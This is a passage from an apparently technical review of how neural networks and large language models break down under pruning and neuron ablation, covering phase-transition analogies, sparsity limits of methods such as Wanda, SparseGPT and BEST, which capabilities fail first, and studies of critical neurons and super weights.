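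They therefore favour another kind of transition, named after the physicists Berezinskii, Kosterlitz and Thouless (BKT). The standard example is a flat grid of tiny magnets that can point in any direction in the plane. At low temperatures, nearby magnets point in similar directions, and the similarity fades slowly with distance, as a power law. Above a critical temperature, pairs of swirls in the pattern separate and move freely, and the similarity fades much faster. Close to the critical temperature, the correlation length grows faster than any power law. The rounded region therefore narrows only with the logarithm of the system's size, which makes the transition very gentle even for a continuous one.

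Pan and colleagues drew the link to neural networks by analogy and did not derive the transition from how the network works. In the eumentia phase, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, which reminded them of how alignment falls as a power of distance in the cold magnet. Their fit also gives an exponent, σ, of 0.8 to 1.0, whereas standard BKT theory gives 0.5.

The data are not enough to distinguish between the two formulas. Pan and colleagues scored each fit by its reduced chi-squared, which should be about 1 if the curves coincide within measurement error.

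| Neurons off in training | BKT-like fit | Ordinary power-law fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 20% | 115 | 114 |
| 30% | 184 | 185 |
| 40% | 106 | 106 |
| 50% | 188 | 181 |

The paper reports that the BKT-like form fits better on average, but the power law fits very slightly better over these five settings. Neither form fits within the error bars. Even in the best case, the typical mismatch is about five times the measurement error.

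The main obstacle to distinguishing the power law from the BKT-like form is the small range of sizes. With the exponents fitted at 10% training dropout, the transition should be 20% narrower at 60,000 images than at 10,000 under either formula. At 6 million images, the width would be about 45% of its value at 10,000 under the power law and 52% under the BKT-like form, a difference that an experiment might begin to detect.

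### A cliff with doubtful foundations

A spiking neural network imitates the brain more closely than an ordinary one. Its neurons build up charge over several time steps and send a pulse when they reach a threshold. *Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (Hamza, 2026) reports that removing 65 critical neurons reduced such a network's accuracy from 87.0% to 14.4%, close to the 10% chance level. Hamza compares this result to the critical brain hypothesis, the idea that the brain operates near a phase transition.

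The evidence for this cliff is weak. The 65 "neurons" are input features in an artificial dataset with 784 features, so removing them takes away information before the network has processed any of it. The drop also appears at only one setting. Hamza kept the share of inputs removed at 70% and varied the score above which inputs count as critical, and accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 87.8% until that threshold reached 0.9. But his results list the 65 inputs as protected at that threshold, which contradicts the claim that he removed them. His scores are also inconsistent, because he gives the lowest score of any input as 0.649 but counts only 412 of the 784 inputs as scoring above 0.5.

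Another comparison in the same study is more informative, although some of the methods remove single weights and others remove whole inputs. All the figures are accuracies for the same spiking network on the same artificial data.

| Share removed | Random weights | Lowest gradient score first | Combined score, in stages with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.4% | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 74.2% | 91.6% |
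| 70% | 58.3% | 11.1% | 87.2% |
| 80% | 34.2% | 10.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 86.8% |

The gradient score estimates how strongly the loss changes with an input's weights, and it is also used to identify the 65 critical inputs. Keeping the highest-scoring 30% of inputs preserves all 65, but the network still fails. Hamza explains that the scores go out of date as pruning changes the network, and his method recalculates them at each stage. A poor or outdated ranking can therefore cause an abrupt failure that random removal and better pruning both avoid.

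### The case for a universal law

Physicists call a transition universal when very different systems approach it with the same exponents. Random graphs, for example, all have β = 1, although their thresholds differ. So even if neural networks shared a set of exponents, we would still have to find out where a given network breaks (see the later discussion of forecasting).

Pesce and colleagues suggest that their networks belong to a common universality class because the exponents for accuracy and prediction entropy were qualitatively consistent. This is modest support, since both quantities come from the same networks and must reach their lowest values at about the same time. The sample is also small for a claim about neural networks in general, with only two architectures and two datasets, and one of the four combinations gave no reliable exponent.

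The studies don't support a common law either. The Hopfield network has a discontinuous transition, Pesce and colleagues fit an ordinary continuous one, and Pan and colleagues prefer the BKT form. These results don't contradict one another, because the experiments differ in almost everything. One deletes random connections from a memory with feedback, another deletes the smallest weights and retrains, and the third switches off random neurons without retraining. Each could have its own kind of transition, but then the kind would depend on the method of removal and would not be a general property of neural networks.

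The tasks are another limitation. Recognising one of ten digits is so easy that a network can do it with 2% of its weights, which means accuracy can stay level while most of the weights are removed. Both of Pesce's networks declined earlier and more smoothly on the harder characters. If that trend continues, the sharp collapse on MNIST may be a poor guide to how networks with little spare capacity fail.

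These classifier experiments most lack a finite-size scaling analysis that uses the network's width as the size. Pan and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their map for widths between 50 and 200 and depths from two to five layers, and found that the boundaries between the phases moved. The boundary between eumentia and amentia, which separates networks that can learn from those that never do, became sharper in wider networks. For networks that had learned and then lost neurons, they report only that the boundary seemed to stop moving as depth increased, and that deeper networks were too hard to train to confirm this.

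## How much of a large model can be pruned before it breaks?

Pesce and colleagues could remove 98% of a digit classifier's weights because they retrained the network after every small cut. Retraining a language model with billions of weights takes far more compute, so most methods for large models prune once and do little or no repair afterward. Models pruned this way break after losing anywhere from less than 10% to more than 70% of the model. With enough retraining, some measures show no breaking point even when 99% is removed.

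### What researchers remove

The smallest removable piece is a single weight, which the pruning program sets to zero. Scattered zeros do the least harm, but ordinary chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so the model runs faster only with special software. Engineers can restrict the zeros to a regular pattern, such as two in every four neighbouring weights, which some graphics chips can use to run the model faster. They can also delete whole channels (a neuron with all its weights), attention heads or layers, which leaves a smaller model that runs faster on any machine.

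Pruning does more damage when the algorithm is restricted in which weights it can remove. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and an original perplexity of 5.1. Perplexity rose to 6.5 when the algorithm could choose the weights freely, to 8.1 when it had to remove four of every eight neighbouring weights, and to 10.4 when it had to remove two of every four. Removing whole neurons does even more damage. In the older LLaMA-7B, removing half the individual weights raised perplexity from 5.7 to 7.3, but removing the 10% of neurons with the weakest output raised it to 16, and removing 20% raised it to 98. None of these models was fine-tuned after pruning.

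Layers are a special case because residual connections carry the signal past any that are removed. Gromov et al. could delete 20% to 55% of the layers before multiple-choice scores fell.

### How Wanda chooses weights

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of the size of the signals they multiply. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on a signal of 50 and a weight of 2 on a signal of 1. The first weight adds 5 to the neuron's sum and the second adds 2, but magnitude pruning removes the first. Large language models contain many such cases, because a few of the numbers that pass between their layers are about 100 times larger than the rest.

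Sun and colleagues designed a method called Wanda to take this into account. It gives each weight a score:

score = |weight| × size of the incoming signal

The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the tokens in a sample text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 128 passages of web text through the model and record the size of every signal that enters the first layer.
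2. Score all the weights in that layer.
3. For each neuron, rank its incoming weights by score and set the lowest-scoring share, say half, to zero.
4. Run the sample text through the pruned layer, use the result as the input to the next layer, and repeat.

Wanda does not change the weights that remain after pruning. It ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its incoming weights. In language models, this worked better than ranking all the weights in a layer together, though not in image classifiers.

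A few months earlier, *SparseGPT* (2023) introduced a slower method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal. The table shows the perplexity of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, under all three methods.

| Weights removed | Magnitude pruning | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 20% | about 9,000 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
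| 30% | about 10,000 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 40% | about 10,000 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| 50% | about 10,000 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

Magnitude pruning ruins the model somewhere between 10% and 20% of weights removed. Wanda removes 20% with no measurable harm, so magnitude pruning fails at that level because it removes the wrong weights rather than too many.

Larger models tolerate more pruning. Sun and colleagues found that removing half the weights with Wanda lowered LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tests by almost 6 points (60.0% to 54.2%), but lowered LLaMA-65B's by only 0.3 points. *SparseGPT* reports minor losses at 50% to 60% sparsity in two models with about 175 billion weights.

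### The wall at 60%

*The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines essential sparsity as the sparsity beyond which performance declines much faster with each further removal, when researchers delete the smallest weights all at once, without retraining. The definition specifies the pruning method, which matters because the faster decline in OPT-13B starts below 20% sparsity under magnitude pruning and at around 40% under Wanda.

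By 2025 many researchers regarded 50% to 60% sparsity as the limit for pruning language models. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) argued that this limit comes from the pruning methods. Most methods prune one layer at a time and try to keep its output close to the original. Small errors in each layer pass into the next and add up, and no step measures whether the whole model still predicts text well. The paper's method, ELSA, keeps two copies of the weights. It trains one to predict text, forces the other to have the required number of zeros, and pulls the two together until they agree. In a small model with 125 million weights, raising sparsity from 60% to 80% increased perplexity from 50 to over 1,000 with SparseGPT, but only from 43 to 47 with ELSA.

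A year later, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, pruned further using older techniques. Its method, called BEST, removes weights in 50 small steps during the first half of a training run, then trains the remaining weights for the second half. It scores each weight by its squared size times a measure of how sensitive the loss is to it, and ranks all the weights in the model together. The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, which is 5.5 before pruning.

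| Weights removed | Magnitude, no retraining | SparseGPT, no retraining | Magnitude, then retraining | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44,000 | 26 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | no valid number | 1,514 | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 170,000 | 5,619 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| 99% | no valid number | no valid number | 50.4 | 19.7 |

At 70% sparsity, a model pruned by magnitude produces nonsense, while one pruned with SparseGPT performs poorly. After retraining, their perplexities are nearly the same, at 7.72 for magnitude pruning and 7.74 for SparseGPT. A collapse right after pruning is therefore a poor guide to how well the remaining weights can perform once retrained.

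The last column shows no cliff. Converted to loss, BEST's figures rise from 1.70 in the intact model to 2.02, 2.45, 2.60 and 2.98. Removing weights gradually helps mainly at very high sparsity. When Jang and colleagues removed the weights in one step, with the same scores and the same amount of training, perplexity was 0.01 higher at 70% sparsity and 8.68 higher at 99%. BEST needs 524 million tokens of text and about ten hours on four graphics processors to repair the model, while SparseGPT takes a quarter of an hour on one.

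Even without retraining, the text used to score a model's weights can change how much can be pruned before the model breaks. In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) changed only this text and kept the pruning algorithm fixed. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The pruned model solved 4.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems when the weights were scored on ordinary web text, and 54.8% when they were scored on the model's own solutions, with more emphasis on the steps that had mattered for right answers. Better text delays the collapse but does not prevent it. A 7-billion-weight model pruned in this way still solved about 46% of the problems with 70% of its weights removed, but fewer than 5% with 80% removed.

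The same pruning can also affect models differently. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wanda at 50% sparsity left a Mistral model with a perplexity of 9.8 and a Llama-3 model with 55.6.

### Cliffs in image models

In *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026) pruned image classifiers and fine-tuned them afterward to find the point where they broke. The accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, dropped abruptly at about 98% sparsity when they removed single weights and at about 90% when they removed channels. A vision transformer (ViT) had a similar drop at about 60% when they removed parts of its attention and MLP modules. The drops were abrupt whether they pruned in rounds or all at once. They suggest that the transformer fails earlier because its layers depend on each other more and it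 has less redundancy. Its task may also have been harder, since it had to distinguish 200 classes of image, while most of the VGG16 tests used ten.

"Cliff" has a mild meaning here, since its edge is where the drop in accuracy from one sparsity level to the next grows by more than half a percentage point. This again identifies a corner, and much of the ability can survive beyond it. With a pruning rule that adapts the cuts to each layer, VGG16 still classified 91.3% of images correctly at 99.0% sparsity and 89.6% at 99.43%. The transformer scored 38% at 65% sparsity, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

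Liu and colleagues also found that the damage was concentrated in a few layers. They compared the signals inside pruned and intact networks and counted how many had changed sign. In two badly damaged layers, about 56% had changed sign, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 28% in the next layer. In the transformer, the number of surviving channels changed noticeably in only two types of module as sparsity rose from 64% to 71%. This is weaker evidence about where the damage lay, because it shows where the pruning algorithm made its last cuts.

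They then tried to repair the networks with a method called BRIDGE, which prunes past the cliff and restores a small number of weights or channels:

1. Compare each layer's signals with those of the intact network and select the layers that differ most.
2. Let a small controller, trained by trial and error, decide how much to restore in each of those layers.
3. Within a layer, restore the weights or channels with the largest estimated effect on the loss, and fine-tune the network.

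Compared with ordinary pruning at the same sparsity, this raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points when pruning single weights and up to 4.8 points when pruning channels in the main experiments. For VGG16 with channels removed, it raised accuracy from just under 80% to just over 80%.

These gains are real, but they amount to a few points in a network close to failure and don't show recovery from collapse. Choosing the right weights to restore also mattered less in VGG16 than in EfficientNetB0. In VGG16 at 99.43% sparsity, BRIDGE reached 90.1%, while restoring randomly chosen weights in fixed proportions reached 89.7%. In EfficientNetB0 at 99.33% sparsity, the figures were 85.1% and 82.9%, and the random repair left the network worse than ordinary pruning did.

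### Which capabilities go first?

A single score for a whole model can hide large differences between its abilities. In *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression*, Han, Hu and Shen (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's performance on two broad kinds of task. They pruned the model and trained small routers that let some tokens skip a layer. They measured sparsity as the share of computation saved, so pruning 30% and skipping 30% leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the computation, a sparsity of 51%.

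At 30% sparsity, the model retained about 90% of its original performance on seven multiple-choice tests of language understanding and about 70% at predicting text. Between 30% and 60% sparsity, it lost a further 25% of its original test performance. Its ability to predict text fell quickly up to 10% sparsity and then declined almost linearly.

The test scores bend more sharply than those percentages suggest. Guessing would score about 36% on these seven tests, and the intact model averages about 73%. Measured from the guessing level, the model kept roughly 80% of its ability at 30% sparsity and only about 30% at 60%. The decline steepens at around 30% sparsity, but it is spread over the next 30 percentage points rather than happening in a jump.

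More specific abilities separate more clearly. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared recalling facts from training with using information in the prompt. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT and recorded how far they could go before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

| Task | Highest sparsity within the limit |
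|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answer web-search questions from memory | 40% |
| Answer trivia questions with the relevant text supplied | 50% |
| Learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Give an invented answer found in the text instead of the true one | 70% |

The two trivia rows are the most informative because their questions come from the same collection and differ mainly in whether the prompt contains the answer. The last task is the strictest test of whether a model uses the prompt, since a model that relies on its memory gets it wrong. Jin and colleagues saw the same order when they compared separately trained models of different sizes, so it doesn't seem to be specific to pruning.

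Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, found several breaking points in one reasoning model with 70 billion weights, again pruned with SparseGPT. MuSiQue questions require several remembered facts, AIME is a mathematics competition, FOLIO tests logic, and Temporal Sequences questions require working out when somebody could have done something, given their schedule.

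| Weights removed | MuSiQue | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 12.4% |

At 60% sparsity, this model fails at competition mathematics but is still almost perfect at reading schedules. Its score on the schedule task then drops 80 points in a single pruning step. The final scores on that task are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers by then. Each figure comes from a single run. AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 56.7% to 26.7% means the model went from solving 17 problems to solving eight.

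Zhang and colleagues conclude that harder tasks fail earlier, which fits the table well. They also conclude that pruning harms stored knowledge more than reasoning, but this is less certain because AIME fails only one step after MuSiQue, and Jang and colleagues found the opposite order in Qwen3-8B pruned with BEST.

| Weights removed | Perplexity | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Factual questions from memory (NQ-Open) |
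|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9 | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| 70% | 9.0 | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 16.1 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 23.4 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

By 70% sparsity, the model had lost two thirds of its score in mathematics and less than half of its score on facts. In one mathematics problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and works 45 hours. The pruned model correctly calculated the overtime rate of $12, but then added $12 to $400 without first multiplying it by the five overtime hours. At 95% sparsity, it only repeated phrases from the question.

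As with exact matching, small errors multiply over a long answer. If a task has five independent steps, a drop in accuracy per step from 97% to 78% lowers the score from 88% to 28%. The order in which abilities fail therefore depends partly on how many steps in a row each test requires a model to get right. Jin's tasks needed only short answers, which may be why the ability to use the prompt looked so robust there.

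### Reasoning models that fail to stop

*Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that heavy pruning can reduce the accuracy of models that reason at length and also slow them down by making them write much more.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined what these long answers contain. It tested pruned versions of a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems that the intact model had solved. At 50% sparsity, the pruned model solved 91.7% of the problems, got 4.5% wrong and ran out of space before answering 3.8%. At 60%, it solved 77.8%, got 5.4% wrong and failed to finish 16.8%, so almost all of the additional failures were unfinished answers.

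About 41% of the unfinished texts already contained the right answer, typically around an eighth of the way through. The model then kept generating checks, doubts and repetition. Allowing four times as much text added at most three correct answers in any setting.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the pruned model could still detect the end of a solution. They fed it the intact model's text and measured the probability it gave to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the intact model had stopped. On a set of competition problems, that probability was 99.8% at 50% sparsity, 95.7% at 60% and 3.6% at 70%. This is a graded measure of a single skill, so the scoring rule can't have produced the drop. It is one of the better examples of a steep threshold in a large model, although three sparsity levels are too few to show how narrow the drop is.

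The researchers partly repaired the looping at 60% sparsity without changing any weights. They measured the average difference between the model's internal signals when it finished and when it looped, then added that difference to the residual path as the model wrote. This raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points across three models, each tested at two sparsity levels. Retraining helped much more on programming problems at 60% sparsity, raising the 7-billion-weight model's score from 14.7% to 33.4%, so the model had lost more than the ability to stop. However, the retraining text came from a larger intact model, so the pruned model may have learned new skills as well as recovering old ones.

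### One threshold or many?

Liu and colleagues see the breaking point as an intrinsic property of each model, because performance dropped suddenly under both gradual and one-step pruning. Han and colleagues also argue for an underlying limit. When they combined pruning with skipped layers, performance on their understanding tests still began to fall sharply, but at about 30% sparsity instead of about 20%. They also found that pruning and skipping exploit some of the same redundancy. A model with 10% of its weights pruned kept 95% of its performance, but when about half the tokens also skipped each layer, it kept only 84% of the performance of an unpruned model with the same skipping.

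The evidence from language models suggests that there are many thresholds. Whether a model still works after pruning can depend on the rule used to rank its weights, as with OPT-13B at 20%, or on the sample text used, as with Qwen3-1.7B at 50%. In Zhang's 70-billion-weight model, different tasks fail at pruning levels some 30 percentage points apart, even when the method is the same. An abrupt failure under two pruning schedules is fairly weak evidence that the threshold is intrinsic to the model, because both schedules can share the same way of choosing weights and the same fine-tuning.

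A model could still have one limit for each task, the largest share of weights that any method could remove without ruining performance on that task. As in network dismantling, nobody can compute this limit because there are far too many sets of weights to try, but every successful pruning gives a lower bound on it. For predicting ordinary text, that lower bound rose from about 60% to more than 90% between 2023 and 2026, so the true limit was higher than the earlier results suggested.

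Retraining also changes what the experiment measures. Jang and colleagues pruned a model of 1.3 billion weights by 90.5%, to about the size of an unpruned 125-million-weight model. The pruned model had a perplexity of 25.2, compared with 27.6 for the unpruned one. A 1.5-billion-weight model cut by two thirds reached 12.0, compared with 12.9 for an unpruned model of half a billion weights. A heavily pruned and retrained model thus predicts text only slightly better than an unpruned model of similar size, so its removal curve should follow the usual smooth relation between size and loss. On this view, the abrupt failures after one-shot pruning come mostly from unrepaired errors, and a shortage of weights makes loss worsen more gradually. This explanation fits text prediction better than mathematics, where Qwen3-8B lost most of its ability by 70% sparsity despite the retraining.

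## Can damage to a few neurons or weights destroy a large model?

Removing three or four carefully chosen neurons, or even a single weight, can stop some language models from producing readable text. Several groups have found this using different methods, so the effect is real. It is less clear how many models are this fragile, and whether the damage also destroys the knowledge stored in the model.

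### The search for critical neurons

Qin and colleagues tested 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to a 30-token Wikipedia passage 100 times and ranked each model's neurons by their reaction. They then silenced the top-ranked neurons one by one until perplexity on that passage had risen at least tenfold.

This took between 3 and 45 neurons, and only 3 in six of the models. The table shows the effect on perplexity for a larger collection of Wikipedia articles.

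| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Size gave no protection, since silencing three neurons was enough to destroy both the smallest and the largest model. Most critical neurons were in layers near the input or the output and belonged to the last step of the MLP, which adds its result to the residual path. The search found the same neurons with any text of at least ten tokens. Fine-tuning didn't change which neurons were critical. Silencing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also ruined the base model Llama-3-70B, raising its perplexity from 4.4 to 33 million.

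Random removal did far less harm. When Qin's group silenced up to 1,000 random neurons in three models of about 70 billion weights, perplexity rose only gradually.

The largest perplexities in the table exaggerate the differences between models. Gemma has a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of about 256,000. A higher perplexity means the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens, but this makes it no less useful than guessing. The rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude mentioned in the paper's abstract occurred in Gemma-7B. The perplexity of the 72-billion-weight model, which the abstract mentions alongside that rise, increased about 2,200-fold.

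### Any one of four neurons keeps the model working

The best evidence for an abrupt failure comes from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have four critical neurons. Qin and colleagues silenced every combination of the four. The loss column is calculated from the 1B model's perplexities.

| Neurons silenced | Perplexity, 1B model | Largest rise in loss, 1B model | Perplexity, 3B model |
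|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.03 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.09 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.33 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 11.4 | 387,000 |

In the 1B model, removing three of the four neurons raises the loss by at most 0.33, and removing the last one adds about 11 more. Loss is a graded measure, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have produced this jump. The jump also can't have come from removing too much at once, because a single neuron is the smallest unit the experiment can remove.

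Judging by the figures, the four neurons look more like backups for a single function than the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe. If the neurons were only a circuit in which each depends on the others, losing any one should break it. They resemble a layer of four neurons in the connectivity model, where a path stays open until the last neuron is removed. The 3B model fits this description less well, because removing one particular set of three neurons more than doubles its perplexity.

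Another test varied the strength of the critical neurons' signals. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving all seven signals raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. At 30% of normal strength, perplexity was 2,194, and at zero it was 3.9 million. So signal strength has a threshold too, somewhere between 30% and 50%. Reversing the sign of the signals at full strength gave a perplexity of just 26, so the model apparently depends much more on their size than on their sign.

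### What the stopping rule guarantees

A search that stops when perplexity has risen tenfold will find a "critical set" in any model that gets steadily worse, however slowly. Finding such a set in all 21 models is therefore weak evidence that they fail abruptly.

Qin's group tested how much the rule mattered by changing the required rise in three models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached both a sixfold and a thousandfold rise at three neurons, so losing the third neuron must have caused a very large jump. Gemma-7B also needed three neurons, even for a rise of 20 orders of magnitude. But Qwen2.5-32B, which reached a tenfold rise at 45 neurons, did not reach a hundredfold rise within 1,000. Its loss rose from 2.0 to 4.6, which is severe damage, but it did not collapse as the others did.

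The rule also doesn't guarantee that every neuron in a set matters. The search removes neurons in ranked order, so some of Qwen2.5-32B's 45 neurons could rank highly even though removing them does no harm. The subset test rules this out only for the two small Llama models.

### One weight in seven billion

Silencing a neuron at the end of an MLP in Llama-7B is equivalent to deleting its 11,008 incoming weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting just one such weight to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, close to the roughly 29% expected from guessing. Deleting 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

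"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" found that removing a single weight, which it calls a super weight, can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Most of the models it examined have no more than three super weights, and none has more than six.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models whose super-weight positions Yu's group had published. Perplexity rose drastically in all five. In Mistral-7B, deleting a single weight reduced accuracy on a four-option science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance level.

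They then deleted the two largest weights in the relevant matrices of five newer models, with no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they chose the weights by size alone, which Yu's group had already found to be a poor guide. Two of the unharmed models were Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qin's group found four critical neurons in the instruction-tuned versions of these. If those neurons can compensate for one another, deleting one or two weights would have little effect even in the right place.

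Some mixture-of-experts models seem sturdier. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several such models. All had weights that looked like super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when he set them to zero. He suggests that training methods that spread the work evenly over the experts keep any one weight from becoming indispensable, though he did not test this. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of whole experts can also be critical. The weights that Wesel removed from Qwen3-MoE lie in those same experts.

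### Keystone neurons and the question of counting

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are strongly active on every kind of task. They gave each model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a question in another language, and kept the neurons that ranked near the top on all four. They then silenced a growing share of these until the model failed, and called the silenced neurons keystone neurons. Other prompts of the same four kinds produced mostly the same set.

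Silencing the keystone neurons reduced every model they tested to a score of zero on all four kinds of task. But their sets are much larger than Qin's for the same models:

| Model | Critical neurons (Qin) | Keystone neurons (Ji) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 1,077 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 2,090 |

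The two groups used different rankings and different definitions of failure, and Ji's group increased the number of silenced neurons in larger steps. A count of critical neurons is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number whose silencing would cause failure, and it depends on the search method, much as an ordinary network's failure threshold depends on the attack strategy.

They also disagree about how many neurons a model has in total. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which gives 1,245,184 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qin and colleagues report critical neurons as a share of the total, and their share for Llama-3-8B implies about 226 million neurons, about 180 times as many for a model of the same size. Their conference slides call the same figure a share of all parameters, which can't be right either, since three out of 72 billion would be a far smaller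 share. The often-repeated "three out of more than a billion" therefore depends on an unusual way of counting. A 70-billion-weight Llama model has about 6 million neurons by Ji's method, though three is still a tiny share of that.

The choice of total matters more for the comparison with random removal. Qin's 1,000 random neurons make up less than one in a million by their own count, and less than 0.02% by Ji's. A model could survive that and still be quite fragile. Ji and colleagues took random removal much further in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

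| Random neurons silenced | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| 1,408 | 70.5% | 47.8% | 12.0 |
| 8,576 | 57.9% | 22.0% | 14.9 |
| 14,272 | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19.0 |
| 43,136 | 21.4% | 0% | 142 |
| 144,064 | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

When neurons are removed at random, scores start to fall somewhere after the first 1,400 and then decline steadily, without any single large drop. Bringing every score to zero takes 144,064 randomly chosen neurons but only 90 keystone neurons, a ratio of about 1,600 to one. The model is still vulnerable to random damage, as it loses all its mathematical ability when 3% to 4% of its neurons are gone.

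Removing the same number of neurons, chosen for their large weights, did not reproduce the collapse either. The general knowledge score fell only to 67.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell much further, from 75.7% to 45.2%, but not to zero.

### Four neurons in one model, thousands in another

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* compares two models that describe images, each with about 7 billion weights. In LLaVA, silencing the same four neurons destroyed the output for all ten kinds of object in the test. In InstructBLIP, this took between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons from the same part of the MLP, depending on the object.

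The researchers attributed the difference to architecture, but they also ranked the two models' neurons differently. For LLaVA they used the size of each neuron's signal, and for InstructBLIP they multiplied this by a gradient, which estimates how strongly the neuron affects the loss. Qin's group had found that ranking neurons by gradients missed the critical ones, so InstructBLIP may have a small critical set that the search missed.

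Their stopping rule is also more biased towards sudden failures than Qin's. It requires perplexity to rise tenfold in a single step, so a model that got worse gradually would never count as collapsed, however bad it became.

The paper describes even the larger numbers as a tiny fraction of the model because it divides the number of neurons by the number of parameters. InstructBLIP's language model has about 131,000 neurons of this type, so 14,400 is 11% of them. Losing that many is ordinary heavy damage, unlike losing four neurons in LLaVA.

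In the same study, removing 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes the image, left the model's descriptions matching the picture no better than chance, but perplexity rose at most about fourfold. The model still wrote sentences, but about the wrong things. The critical neurons are in the language model, and silencing them made the model fail even on questions without an image.

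### Unreadable output and lost knowledge

After Qin's group silenced the critical neurons, three models with about 70 billion weights each scored zero on seven tests. Guessing would have scored about 25% on one of these tests, which has four options per question, so the models had stopped giving valid answers. Llama-3.3-70B responded to every sample question with a row of backslashes.

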